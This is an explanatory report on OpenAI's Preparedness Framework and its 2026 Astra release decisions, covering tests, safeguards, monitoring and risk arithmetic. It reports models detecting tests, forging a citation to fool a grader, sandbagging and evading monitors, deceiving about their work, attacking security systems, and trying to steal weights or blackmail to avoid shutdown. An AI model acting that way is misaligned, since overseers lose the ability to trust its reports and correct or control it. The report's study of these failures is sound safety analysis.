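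## From test results to a recommendation

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) works mainly from a Capabilities Report, which covers what a model can do, and a Safeguards Report, which covers what would stop the model from doing harm. The staff who write these reports choose which tests to run and how to describe the results, so the SAG's advice depends heavily on their choices. This process comes from the 2025 Preparedness Framework. By August 2026, OpenAI had accepted that the framework was outdated, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

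### The Capabilities Report

Every model the framework covers first goes through automated tests, which staff can rerun each time the model changes. The tests measure proxies for a dangerous ability. For example, staff can't ask a model to make a weapon, so they might ask it to troubleshoot a failed laboratory procedure. Before testing, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each test, a score suggesting that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. If staff chose the threshold after seeing a model score 71%, they could easily persuade themselves that it should be 75%.

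A score above the indicative threshold is only a warning. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI notes that some tests can help rule out a capability but cannot establish that a model has it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a dangerous ability, and a test flags 95 of them along with 135 of the 900 harmless ones. Only 41% of the 230 flagged models are dangerous, so a high score does not establish that a model has the ability. Of the 770 models the test clears, 5 are dangerous, or less than 1%. A low score in this example is strong evidence that a model lacks the ability, but only if the test does catch 95% of dangerous models.

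If staff need better evidence, they can carry out a "deep dive". This may involve experts trying to get dangerous help from the model, a laboratory study, an assessment by an outside organisation, or anything else the SAG requests. Deep dives take more time and money than automated tests, but OpenAI also runs them periodically to check that the automated tests still work.

Staff compile the automated results in the Capabilities Report, along with any observations that should affect how the SAG interprets them. If the answers to a test had leaked into the model's training data, for instance, the report should mention it. The SAG then has three main options:

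- It can find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend the corresponding safeguards.
- If the scores stayed below their indicative thresholds, it can find that the model has not crossed and recommend no further action.
- It can ask for a deep dive.

OpenAI describes the finding as a holistic judgment, in which the quality of the tests counts as well as the scores. The SAG needs this freedom to discount a bad test, but could also use it to discount a good test with an unwelcome result. The framework limits this somewhat by allowing a finding of "not crossed" only for models that scored below the indicative thresholds. It doesn't specify what the SAG may conclude if a model scores above them and a later deep dive is reassuring.

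Staff are supposed to start work on safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for the SAG's finding. This saves time, and a product team has less reason to dispute a finding that its model is dangerous if the safeguards are nearly ready.

### Why a test result is a lower bound

OpenAI treats the result of any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model could do in real use. A model may fail a test only because the testers used the wrong instructions or tools. It can also become more capable after the tests, even if nobody retrains it, because people keep improving scaffolding, the software that gives models tools and lets them retry failed steps.

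thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, made a related argument about the framework's first version. No test team, however skilled, can get as much out of a model as the whole internet will after release, so developers should set their thresholds on the assumption that others will go further.

The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of system once in every 100 tries. Testers who try 20 times have an 82% chance of seeing no successes (0.99^20), but an attacker who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This is a bigger problem for cyber tests than for biological ones, because a hacker can often fail hundreds of times and keep trying, and someone growing a pathogen usually can't.

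A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model might do well in a virology exam because it has memorised the textbook, yet be of little use to someone whose cell cultures keep dying. The score is a lower bound on how well the model can do in the exam, but staff need separate evidence, for example from laboratory studies, that exam results translate into real harm.

### When "cannot rule out" counts as crossing

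If every test gives only a lower bound on a model's capability, no test can prove that the model is below a threshold. OpenAI responds by adding safety margins and, in some cases, by treating a model as having crossed the threshold because the company could not rule that out, even without direct evidence.

OpenAI began tightening its controls on Astra on 7 August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then extended its new monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Tests had confirmed Critical capability by 1 September, up to 25 days after the tightening began.

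The precautions are justified if the harm they can be expected to prevent is greater than the burden they impose. Suppose that treating a Critical model as an ordinary one would be, on average, 100 times as bad as taking the precautions. If the precautions work, they are worth taking whenever the chance that the model is Critical exceeds 1%. Nobody knows the true ratio, but it is probably large for a model that might break into hospitals and power grids.

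OpenAI applies similar reasoning to alerts from its monitoring system. If staff receive an alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary and cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The person who wants to continue has to show that the activity is safe.

However, the Frontier Governance Framework describes the rule as one OpenAI has followed "out of an abundance of caution", and does not commit the company to following it every time. Reviewers could also interpret "cannot rule out" differently. A strict reviewer could apply it to almost any new model, while a lenient one might consider a week of failed attacks enough to rule a capability out. OpenAI could make the rule firmer by deciding before the tests which results would be sufficient, as it already does with indicative thresholds.

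### The Safeguards Report and the residual risk

Once the SAG has found that a model crossed a threshold, the next question is whether the safeguards are good enough. Staff first identify the plausible ways the deployment could lead to severe harm. They choose safeguards against each one, then decide how to measure those safeguards and how effective they need to be.

OpenAI separates harm by a malicious user from harm by a misaligned model acting on its own. Against a malicious user, staff can rely on one or more of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

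| Claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The user cannot get dangerous help from the model | How much effort testers need to get past its refusals |
| Monitors would catch the user in time | How many harmful requests the monitors miss, and how quickly staff respond |
| Only trustworthy people have access | How hard it is for a banned user to return with a new account |

Staff might address the risk of misalignment by arguing that the model cannot carry out a long task alone, that it reliably follows its instructions or good values, that people and other AI systems would stop it, or that it lacks the necessary access. Someone can test the monitors by training an agent to be as hostile as possible, or by pretending to be one, and checking whether they notice. OpenAI also proposes "canary evaluations", in which a model tries to get past a simpler, weaker version of the company's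 security controls. If it can't defeat the weak version, it probably can't defeat the real one.

OpenAI used to check safeguards by rerunning the capability tests with the safeguards switched on, an approach it now calls flawed. A model might refuse every question in a standard test but answer the same questions when someone rewords them. Its low score would be weak evidence of how well it would resist a persistent attacker.

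The Safeguards Report includes an estimate of the residual risk, which is easy to get wrong when several safeguards protect against the same danger. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to get help with a weapon. The model's refusals stop 98% of them, and monitors catch 90% of the remaining 20, so 2 people get through. But anyone skilled enough to get past the refusals is probably better than average at avoiding monitors. If the monitors catch only half of the 20, 10 people get through, five times the original estimate. OpenAI requires the report to describe any notable limitations, which should include the chance that people who get past one safeguard are more likely to get past the next.

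When the SAG assesses the safeguards, it considers the model's capability, the associated harm, how well the safeguards work and the risk that other companies' models already create. A model adds less danger if a rival already offers the same help to everyone, so OpenAI may lower its requirements in response, but only if it has rigorously confirmed the rival's release, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change and remains more protective than the rival. These conditions prevent OpenAI from matching the least careful company, but they would still allow several companies to lower their standards one after another.

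The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or different deployment conditions. The framework does not list a flat refusal as an option. Under the framework, the SAG should also make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. This discourages pointless delays, but it also steers the group towards finding some way to launch. OpenAI's leadership then receives the recommendation and makes the decision.

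Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also records why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes could invalidate that reasoning. For example, if an approval assumes that an expert needs several days to get past the model's refusals, it should lapse when someone publishes a program that does it in a minute. Staff would then have grounds to reopen the decision before anyone got hurt.

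### Risk Reports and safety cases

OpenAI's two reports resemble Anthropic's earlier practice. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic now writes Risk Reports, which assess what its models can do and what protects against each danger in a single document. OpenAI has begun to write safety cases for training.

| | OpenAI's Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Anthropic's Risk Reports | OpenAI's safety cases for training |
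|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The safeguards for one deployment reduce severe risks enough | The models pose a certain level of risk with current measures in place | A training run can safely continue |
| Evidence | Automated tests, deep dives and tests of safeguards | The models' abilities and the measures against each risk | Alignment tests, attacks on the isolation, and monitoring |
| An important assumption | Testers came close to what an attacker could achieve | The company chose the right risks to assess | The model can't escape the isolation unnoticed |
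| Who can challenge it | The SAG, and outside experts if the SAG asks for them | The board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the decision rests partly on other developers' risks | Dissenting staff, senior leaders and some outside assessors |

A Risk Report's conclusion is harder to check than whether a model crossed a threshold. If the company's overall judgment moves from "low risk" to "moderate risk", outsiders may struggle to tell what should change.

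With thresholds, a model that stays below them needs no further safeguards, so staff who want to slow it down have to show that it is dangerous. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie this kind of argument to a given context. This matters because an argument that a model is safe inside an isolated training system does not show that it is safe with access to employees' messages.

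In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety documentation before further training, and by November it said it had introduced safety cases. It does not claim that these match the safety cases used in aviation or nuclear power, which it says would be difficult because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability. An aircraft engineer can usually learn a lot from the previous aircraft, whereas a new model may be able to do things its predecessor could not.

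thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, outlines how OpenAI wants people to challenge these arguments. Staff would write dissents in the form of "pre-mortems", which means imagining that a run has already gone wrong and explaining why. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would then have to approve the run. thezvi would add the board and some technical staff, because all three approvers come from similar levels of management.

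thezvi also worries that OpenAI relies too much on listing risks, because staff can deal with every item on a list and still miss the danger that matters. The Safeguards Report has the same problem, since OpenAI asks staff to address "all plausible known" ways of causing severe harm. Pre-mortems may help here because they encourage people to look for things that aren't on the list.

The incident of 20 September shows why someone should challenge the assumptions behind a training run. OpenAI had counted on monitors to catch a model that reached the live internet, and they did, but staff then took hours to stop the run. A challenger might have asked beforehand how quickly staff could stop the run if the isolation failed. Outsiders may soon ask such questions too. thezvi reports that Transluce, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, will have access to safety-case documents.

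### Adding up several reviews

A board that receives separate reviews for separate hazards has to combine them, and small error rates can add up to large ones. The numbers in this part are an illustration and do not describe any real company. Suppose four independent reviews cover biology, cyber, self-improvement and loss of control, and each wrongly objects to 5% of safe models. The chance that at least one of them objects to a safe model is

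1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 18.5%

Almost one in five safe models would be held back. Reducing that share to 5% would mean wrongly objecting to only about 1.3% of safe models in each review. The easiest way to do that is to require stronger evidence for an objection, but that would also let through more of the dangerous models.

Accepted risks add up in the same way. If four reviews each accept a 1% risk of severe harm in their own areas, the company has accepted about a 3.9% chance of severe harm in at least one area (1 − 0.99^4). To keep the total to 1%, it would have to limit each review to about 0.25%. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks but gives no number, so its reviewers have no total to divide.

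Running four reviews adds little protection against a danger that only one of them tests for. Suppose a model is dangerous only in biology, and the biology review misses 10% of such models. The other three reviews do not test for biological dangers, so the chance of missing this one is still 10%. One of them might hold the model back by mistake, but staff would resolve that objection and release the model. A second, independent biology review that also missed 10% would reduce the chance of a miss to 1%.

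That improvement depends on the two biology teams making different mistakes. If they share a flawed test that misleads both of them 5% of the time, and unrelated mistakes account for the rest of each team's 10% miss rate, both will miss the danger about 5.3% of the time. The second review would then cut the risk roughly in half instead of by nine tenths.

If the four severe harms, each with a 1% risk, always occurred together instead of independently, the chance of any severe harm would fall from 3.9% to 1%. The average number of harms would stay the same, because the company would face a 1% chance of all four at once. Theft of a model's weights could make the hazards almost this correlated, since the thief could remove the model's refusals and would escape the company's monitoring and access controls for every hazard.

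Hazards can also make one another worse. Suppose the cyber reviewers estimate a 1% risk if monitoring works and a 20% risk if it doesn't. They assume that it works, and report 1%. The loss-of-control reviewers separately find a 10% chance that the model can evade monitoring. The cyber risk is then

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

That is almost three times the figure in the cyber review, although neither team made a mistake in its own tests. OpenAI's cyber threat model allows for this kind of interaction. Reviewers could help the board by listing the safeguards their estimates depend on. If three reviews all depend on the same monitor, the board would know to examine it first.

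### How the evidence can mislead a board

These calculations assume that reviewers know how often their tests fail, but reviewers often don't. If testers fail to bring out a model's full abilities, the Capabilities Report will make the model look safer than it is, and reviewers won't be able to see the error from the scores. OpenAI made this kind of mistake with the model that breached Hugging Face in July.

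OpenAI's later rule is to monitor any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, whether or not anyone considers it dangerous. Less therefore depends on capability tests, although the rule does not make them more accurate and someone still has to judge correctly whether a model reaches that level.

A model that recognises a test can mislead reviewers even if the testers do everything else right. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of real tasks, but recognises three quarters of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will measure a rate of 1%, and running more tests of the same kind will make them more confident in the wrong answer. This is why OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise tests and to stop work if that rate passes a set limit. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also wants to prevent automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning. If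 graders rewarded reasoning that looked innocent, the model could learn to hide its intentions from the people monitoring it.

Models can also cheat to get a better score. In October 2025, OpenAI was testing whether a model could support its answers by citing publicly available data. The model could not find the information it needed, so it uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service and later tried to cite that file, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* (2026). A grader that checked only whether the citation led to a supporting document could have marked the answer correct.

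OpenAI disclosed the episode on 16 September 2026, about eleven months later, as one of six previously unreported incidents. It also announced a procedure under which researchers report such behaviour to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. Its training guidelines, published later that month, recommend penalising models that exploit their tests and having both people and AI agents check the training tasks. A board that knows about the episode can ask how graders check citations, since neither the procedure nor the guidelines guarantee that a grader will notice the next forged source.

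Tests sometimes reveal problems before a model is released. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, partly because it was not always honest about what it had done, and OpenAI cancelled its release.

Testing periods have also become shorter. OpenAI studied GPT-4 for six months before release. By April 2025, the company had reportedly shortened its safety reviews significantly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Johannes Heidecke, who led preparedness, said that automation had helped OpenAI strike "a good balance". In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after GPT-6 Astra, and thezvi complained that the release cycle had become too fast.

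Staff can test one model while they launch another, so the time between releases doesn't show how long testing took. Automation saves time without loss of quality if it only repeats a test that already works. But it can do little to speed up studies in which volunteers spend weeks learning laboratory techniques, which OpenAI uses to check that its automated tests measure the right thing. OpenAI has since put more emphasis on taking extra time, and wrote in November that it holds models back when it needs longer to meet its safety standards.

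The people who write the reports may want the launch to go ahead or be short of time. David Robinson wrote the safety reports behind 12 OpenAI launches and resigned after three and a half years at the company, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, he argued that OpenAI rushes from launch to launch, leaving too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

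Robinson wrote the reports that OpenAI publishes, including the one for Astra. These are separate from the internal files that go to the SAG, so his resignation does not show that any Capabilities Report was wrong. But the staff who prepare those files presumably work to the same launch dates, and he was in a good position to know how much time they had. Robinson wants AI companies to operate more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with backup systems that catch human errors. He also thinks new rules will not be enough unless the culture changes, as he explained in a passage that thezvi quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

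The SAG can guard against a biased or hurried report by asking an independent expert to examine the evidence, although the framework does not require this. OpenAI's training guidelines recommend storing records of AI agents' actions where nobody can alter them. OpenAI intended these records mainly for investigating incidents, but a reviewer could also use them to check whether a report's author had left out a bad result.

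## How release decisions are made and what conditions they carry

OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the SAG's advice, but its main decision is usually what conditions to place on a release. A company can sell a model to everyone and block its most dangerous uses, allow those uses for people it has vetted, delay the release until the safeguards improve, or cancel it. OpenAI did all four with its Astra models in August and September 2026.

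### From general release to cancellation

In a general release, anyone can sign up, and the company relies on refusals, classifiers and monitoring to stop the few users who want to cause harm. These safeguards also inconvenience honest users. OpenAI warned before Astra's launch that its checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks with no obvious connection to hacking.

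If these safeguards are too weak for one ability, the company can withhold that ability and release the rest. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, OpenAI limited the public version of GPT-6 Astra to defensive tasks such as secure code review and blocked it from creating exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system. Defensive and offensive uses are hard to separate because both start with looking for flaws. Someone could ask Astra to review code for security problems, then write the exploit by hand or with another model. The block still helps if writing the exploit is the difficult step.

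A company can also offer the withheld ability to people it has vetted. OpenAI's programme for this is called Daybreak. The Preparedness Framework suggests several ways to decide whom to trust, including identity checks and existing relationships with customers. The company can also set different limits on how much each user may use a model and whether they may fine-tune it. OpenAI proposes testing the vetting by having staff try to open a certain number of accounts undetected. Even with good vetting, the company still depends on the customer's own security, because anyone who steals a trusted user's password gets that user's access.

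Delaying a release gives staff time to improve safeguards or collect evidence, and a developer can delay some products while releasing others. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026 for professional use and for other companies to build into their products. It began offering a version of Sol for everyday conversation in ChatGPT six days later, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

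Cancellation is the rarest decision. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argued in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that companies were approaching their own risk thresholds and that their response plans had to include refusing a release. Two months earlier, OpenAI had left outright refusal off the SAG's list of options. OpenAI's leadership could still refuse a release, and did so in September 2026.

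### Why open weights are a different decision

Most of these conditions depend on the company keeping the model on its own servers. Once it publishes the weights, it can no longer monitor requests, ban a user or switch off a feature. A Safeguards Report can normally rest on refusals, monitoring or limits on who has access. With open weights, it can rest only on refusals, which users can train away.

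A developer could instead try to remove the dangerous knowledge before release. OpenAI lists two methods, filtering the training data and "unlearning", or erasing specific knowledge from a trained model. Either could make a model less useful to an amateur. But a skilled user with the right documents could possibly teach the model what its developer had removed, so testers would need to measure how much effort that takes.

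A decision to release an open model also has to remain right for much longer than a decision to host one. If someone finds a new way around the refusals of a hosted model, staff can fix it that week. An open model will still be in circulation years later, when people have better tools for getting dangerous work out of it. A reviewer therefore has to estimate what the model could do with software that doesn't exist yet, and should want a much larger safety margin.

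Open weights let customers run a model on their own machines, adapt it to specialised work and pay less, as Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* explains. The same article cites an estimate by Mozilla, the developer of the Firefox browser, that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones in September 2026. If that gap applied to hacking skills too, other people could have something like Astra's abilities, without Astra's restrictions, by about January 2027. The estimate isn't specific to hacking, where the gap may be wider. Even so, withholding an ability probably delays its spread rather than preventing it, which gives defenders some months to repair their systems.

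OpenAI includes the release of weights among the conditions it could vary by user, so it could give a copy only to a trusted laboratory. It would then rely on that laboratory never to lose the copy.

### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after first warning that the model might have Critical cyber capability. The table lists each step with the relevant part of the Preparedness Framework.

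| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Version 2 of the framework |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical capability; paused Astra work that did not meet new security requirements | Extra safeguards during development for a model that has reached Critical or that OpenAI expects to reach it |
| 18 August | Announced a rewrite of the framework | OpenAI expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model |
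| 28 August | Restarted its largest reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards |
| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release | The SAG judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and leadership decides |
| 3 September | Began the release, with advanced cyber functions restricted | Safeguards in place before deployment, and published reasons for the decision |

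On 7 August, OpenAI paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. Astra work that already met them could continue. Whether OpenAI should have stopped everything depends on how one reads its halt rule, which applies to a model that has reached the threshold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* noted that the August assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. On that reading, no halt was required. But OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it could not rule that out. If it had applied that practice strictly here, the halt rule would have applied from the first evening.

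OpenAI could argue that it had already met the rule's condition, since the rule requires a halt only until the company has specified suitable safeguards. On 7 August it listed isolated testing environments, restricted access to networks and tools, encryption of the weights, and monitoring of all Astra's work as an agent. But this list falls short of a standard because it doesn't include how well the measures have to work. The 2025 framework has pages of detailed practices for High capability and nothing equivalent for Critical.

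The same doubt applies to the restart on 28 August, four days before OpenAI declared Astra Critical. OpenAI says it restarted the run only after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and that it continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. Under its framework, development should have stayed halted until those requirements amounted to a Critical standard. OpenAI described them publicly only in outline, so outsiders can't tell whether they did.

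The release was within the rules, because Version 2 allows OpenAI to deploy a Critical model if the safeguards are good enough. The first version was stricter on paper. Under it, OpenAI scored each model's risk after counting the safeguards and would not release a model that scored above "medium", as Goldman and Kahn reported. As late as February 2025, OpenAI also told governments that it would continue to develop only models that scored "high" or below. Under the first version's scale, which has no equivalent in Version 2, safeguards would have had to lower Astra's score by two levels before OpenAI could sell it.

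### The evidence for Astra's safeguards

OpenAI had good evidence that Astra was dangerous. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Staff suspected that some answers had been in its training data, so they built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed only that summer in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and found two previously unknown flaws while taking it. Working with experts, it also built an attack on a hardened browser that ran Astra's commands on the computer itself after the browser opened a web page.

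The evidence that the safeguards would contain all this is more mixed. OpenAI wanted protection against both misuse by people and unauthorised actions by Astra itself. On a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who made ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and customers also face classifiers that this test left out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a harder test, which the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a series of attempts.

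To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test its models had been taking when they broke into Hugging Face. It added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its assigned task. Sol attacked them in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra did so in none.

Astra had also become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its chain of thought. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately do badly in a test without being detected, and could sometimes do the same with sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages inside innocent-looking reasoning, and it stresses that these results came mostly from tests in which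 it had asked the model to evade monitoring.

This combination is awkward because OpenAI made monitoring a condition of the release. It monitors all external use of Astra with tools, and the system automatically stops actions that look unauthorised. In ChatGPT and Codex, it may ask the user to review the action before Astra continues. For developers who connect to the model through their own software, the task stops. OpenAI regards the model's alignment as the main protection and monitoring as a second layer, so weaker monitoring is tolerable if Astra is as well behaved as the first set of tests suggests.

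### Whether new rules came before the release

OpenAI does not appear to have published revised rules before it released Astra. On 18 August, it wrote that it "will evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. On 3 September, it still judged Astra by the existing framework and mentioned no new version. In late September, it said it was "working on a framework" for its new training practices. OpenAI's *Safety* news page shows no revised Preparedness Framework among the posts from 7 October to 9 November.

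OpenAI says it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release under the existing framework, but wanted a broader approach because of what it was seeing from upcoming models. The Next Web reported that outside organisations are supposed to help revise the framework, and involving them takes time. In August, OpenAI's engineers also had urgent work on isolation and monitoring that should not have waited for a policy document.

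That justifies making the repairs before updating the framework, but it is a weaker reason for releasing the model before the update, because OpenAI chose the launch date and could have moved it. OpenAI broke no promise, since in April 2025 it had said only that it expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model. But updating it first would have let outsiders see what Critical-level safeguards had to achieve before OpenAI announced that Astra's had achieved it. Instead, OpenAI declared the model Critical and the safeguards sufficient in the same post.

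### GPT-6.1 Astra and the question of which review it failed

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had scrapped the launch. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task.

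These findings describe what the model tends to do, but OpenAI's three Tracked Categories concern what a model is able to do, so a model can't cross the cyber threshold by lying about its work. The framework covers deception under Undermining Safeguards, one of the Research Categories, but those have no thresholds, and a finding there does not by itself block a release.

Under version 2, the finding probably belongs in the Safeguards Report for cyber. GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cyber, and its successor very likely was too, so OpenAI needed safeguards against the model's own misconduct as well as against misuse. Those safeguards included the model's character. GPT-6.1 Astra would have failed on them, because after its test results staff could no longer claim in the report that it reliably followed its instructions or showed few signs of deception.

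This works only because the model was also good at hacking. If another model lied just as often and strayed just as far from its instructions, but stayed below the High threshold in every Tracked Category, Version 2 would not require any safeguards against misalignment. Such a model could still badly damage a customer's files or accounts. A loss-of-control review with its own power to hold a release would cover both cases. OpenAI has the beginnings of one in the exploratory tiers of its Frontier Governance Framework, but it still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

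A separate review would also need a published pass mark. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after the cancellation, although its tests had found some related problems. thezvi reports from the system card that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading monitors in some tests. There may have been a clear difference in severity between the two models, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this without a stated limit on deception.

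OpenAI cancelled a product but kept its base model, the network that further training then shapes. It plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on that model while it works on the failings that stopped the release. By November it was describing the decision as a postponement that gave it more time to meet its safety criteria. Keeping the base model makes sense because more training can fix a behaviour more easily than it can remove a skill, but the danger stays inside the company while staff work on it.

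Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision, which came just before its annual developer event and led some users to promise to switch to Anthropic. He notes that investors had been reacting badly to news of safety problems, which counts against the view cynics might take, that the decision was a stunt to make the technology seem powerful. But he objects to OpenAI being the one to decide. He argues that the company had repeatedly failed to secure its models internally, and that even if it keeps behaving sensibly, its competitors have strong incentives to launch anyway.

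### How Anthropic has decided

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 after similar findings. In Anthropic's tests, the model had tried to steal its own weights and to blackmail people who seemed about to shut it down. It would also readily plan terrorist attacks when testers asked. Newman and colleagues recount that Anthropic decided none of this was a major new risk, but added protections against theft of the weights and against "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many different requests.

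The two models were not equally dangerous, so the decision is not as lax as it looks next to the one on GPT-6.1 Astra. A model that blackmails people in a contrived test but can do little else unaided needs fewer precautions than one that might break out of a hardened browser. Findings about behaviour need to go to the same people as findings about ability, because a tendency to deceive that is acceptable in a less capable model can disqualify a more capable one.

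Anthropic has since given its Mythos-class models a restricted release. It also has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and the higher CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. These are roughly comparable to OpenAI's High and Critical levels for biology. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Such a finding doesn't settle whether to release a model, but decision-makers can use it to determine which safeguards they need and to forgo the most demanding ones for now.

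A finding that a model has not reached a capability threshold can be uncertain. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models High in biology and Critical in cyber, and thezvi doubted that they were also Critical in biology but was not confident that they weren't. A company whose model has high ratings in more than one area has to combine conditions for different dangers. Blocking exploits doesn't stop a user from asking about pathogens, so a restriction that satisfies the cyber reviewers may be irrelevant to the biology reviewers.

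OpenAI and Anthropic may soon face harder release decisions. On 24 November, Exame summarised an Axios investigation based on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' discussions. Some of the companies' unreleased models were reportedly harder to control than any model on sale, and employees said that some might never reach the public. The companies discussed options including keeping future frontier models in-house and stopping the training of more advanced ones, but neither had adopted these as a general policy. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model in-house does not eliminate the risk. Doing so removes most of the risk from a model whose main danger is misuse by outsiders, but very little from one that might attack the company's own systems.

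### How competitors affect the rules

Holding back a dangerous model does not make the public safer if a rival releases the same abilities the following week. For example, if anyone can get an exploit from another company's model, strict refusals at OpenAI mostly inconvenience honest programmers. OpenAI's "marginal risk" clause therefore lets it lower its own requirements after a rival releases a poorly protected model. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support the claim that it is more protective.

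The difficulty lies in the word "meaningfully". Suppose, for illustration, that a rival's unprotected model leads to 20 serious attacks a year, and that OpenAI's model would add one with strict safeguards or three with looser ones. Loosening the safeguards raises the total from 21 to 23, an increase of less than 10%, which an executive could describe as not meaningful. But it also triples the attacks carried out with OpenAI's own model. If ten companies loosened their safeguards for the same reason, they would together add 20 attacks a year, as many as the rival's model does.

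On this calculation, the clause is easier to justify if most of the extra attackers would otherwise have used the rival's model, because then they add little to the total. OpenAI would need to know how many would have done so, which is hard to measure. Its promise to stay more protective than the rival is also difficult to check, since a careless developer is unlikely to publish good data about its safeguards. OpenAI also did not commit to restoring the old requirements if the rival improves its safeguards.

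Critics objected as soon as the clause appeared. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that the race to the bottom was speeding up. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, told Goldman and Kahn that competitive pressure, not safety, governed its decisions. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed companies sharing their thinking, but worried that they might give a risk lower priority just as their models came close to posing it.

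OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its September announcements about Astra. It said the safeguards were sufficient in their own right, which is a stronger claim that outside testers can try to disprove.

Anthropic made a more fundamental change in version 3.0 of its RSP, which removed its earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell short. The argument for dropping such a pledge is that a careful company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful ones and lose its influence over how the industry behaves. Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must now jointly approve some decisions, which partly substitutes for the pledge.

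The objection is that a pledge matters most when the company would rather not keep it. Anthropic still delayed pre-training in 2026, and OpenAI paused without knowing what its rivals were doing, which shows that companies can slow down without a binding promise. But these delays lasted only weeks and each company chose its own timing, so they are poor evidence of what either would do if stopping meant falling a year behind.

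Competition can also distort the argument in the other direction. Max von Thun, of the Open Markets Institute, told Tom's Hardware that the companies sincerely held many of their views on safety, but that cheaper rivals left them commercially vulnerable. A company in that position has a financial reason to describe open-weight models as dangerous, whether or not they are. Newman and colleagues propose taking at least some control of the thresholds away from the companies and having governments, academics and civil society help set them. They point out that food and drug manufacturers are not the sole judges of whether their products are safe.

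### Reopening a release

A release approval is based on what the company knew at the time. OpenAI has made a general promise to reassess failing safeguards, and for Astra it backed that promise with a round-the-clock programme to investigate newly discovered jailbreaks. Most new evidence will lead to a small repair, such as retraining a classifier, refusing a wider range of requests from suspicious accounts, or suspending one feature. Withdrawing the whole model gets harder every month as more customers build their work around it.

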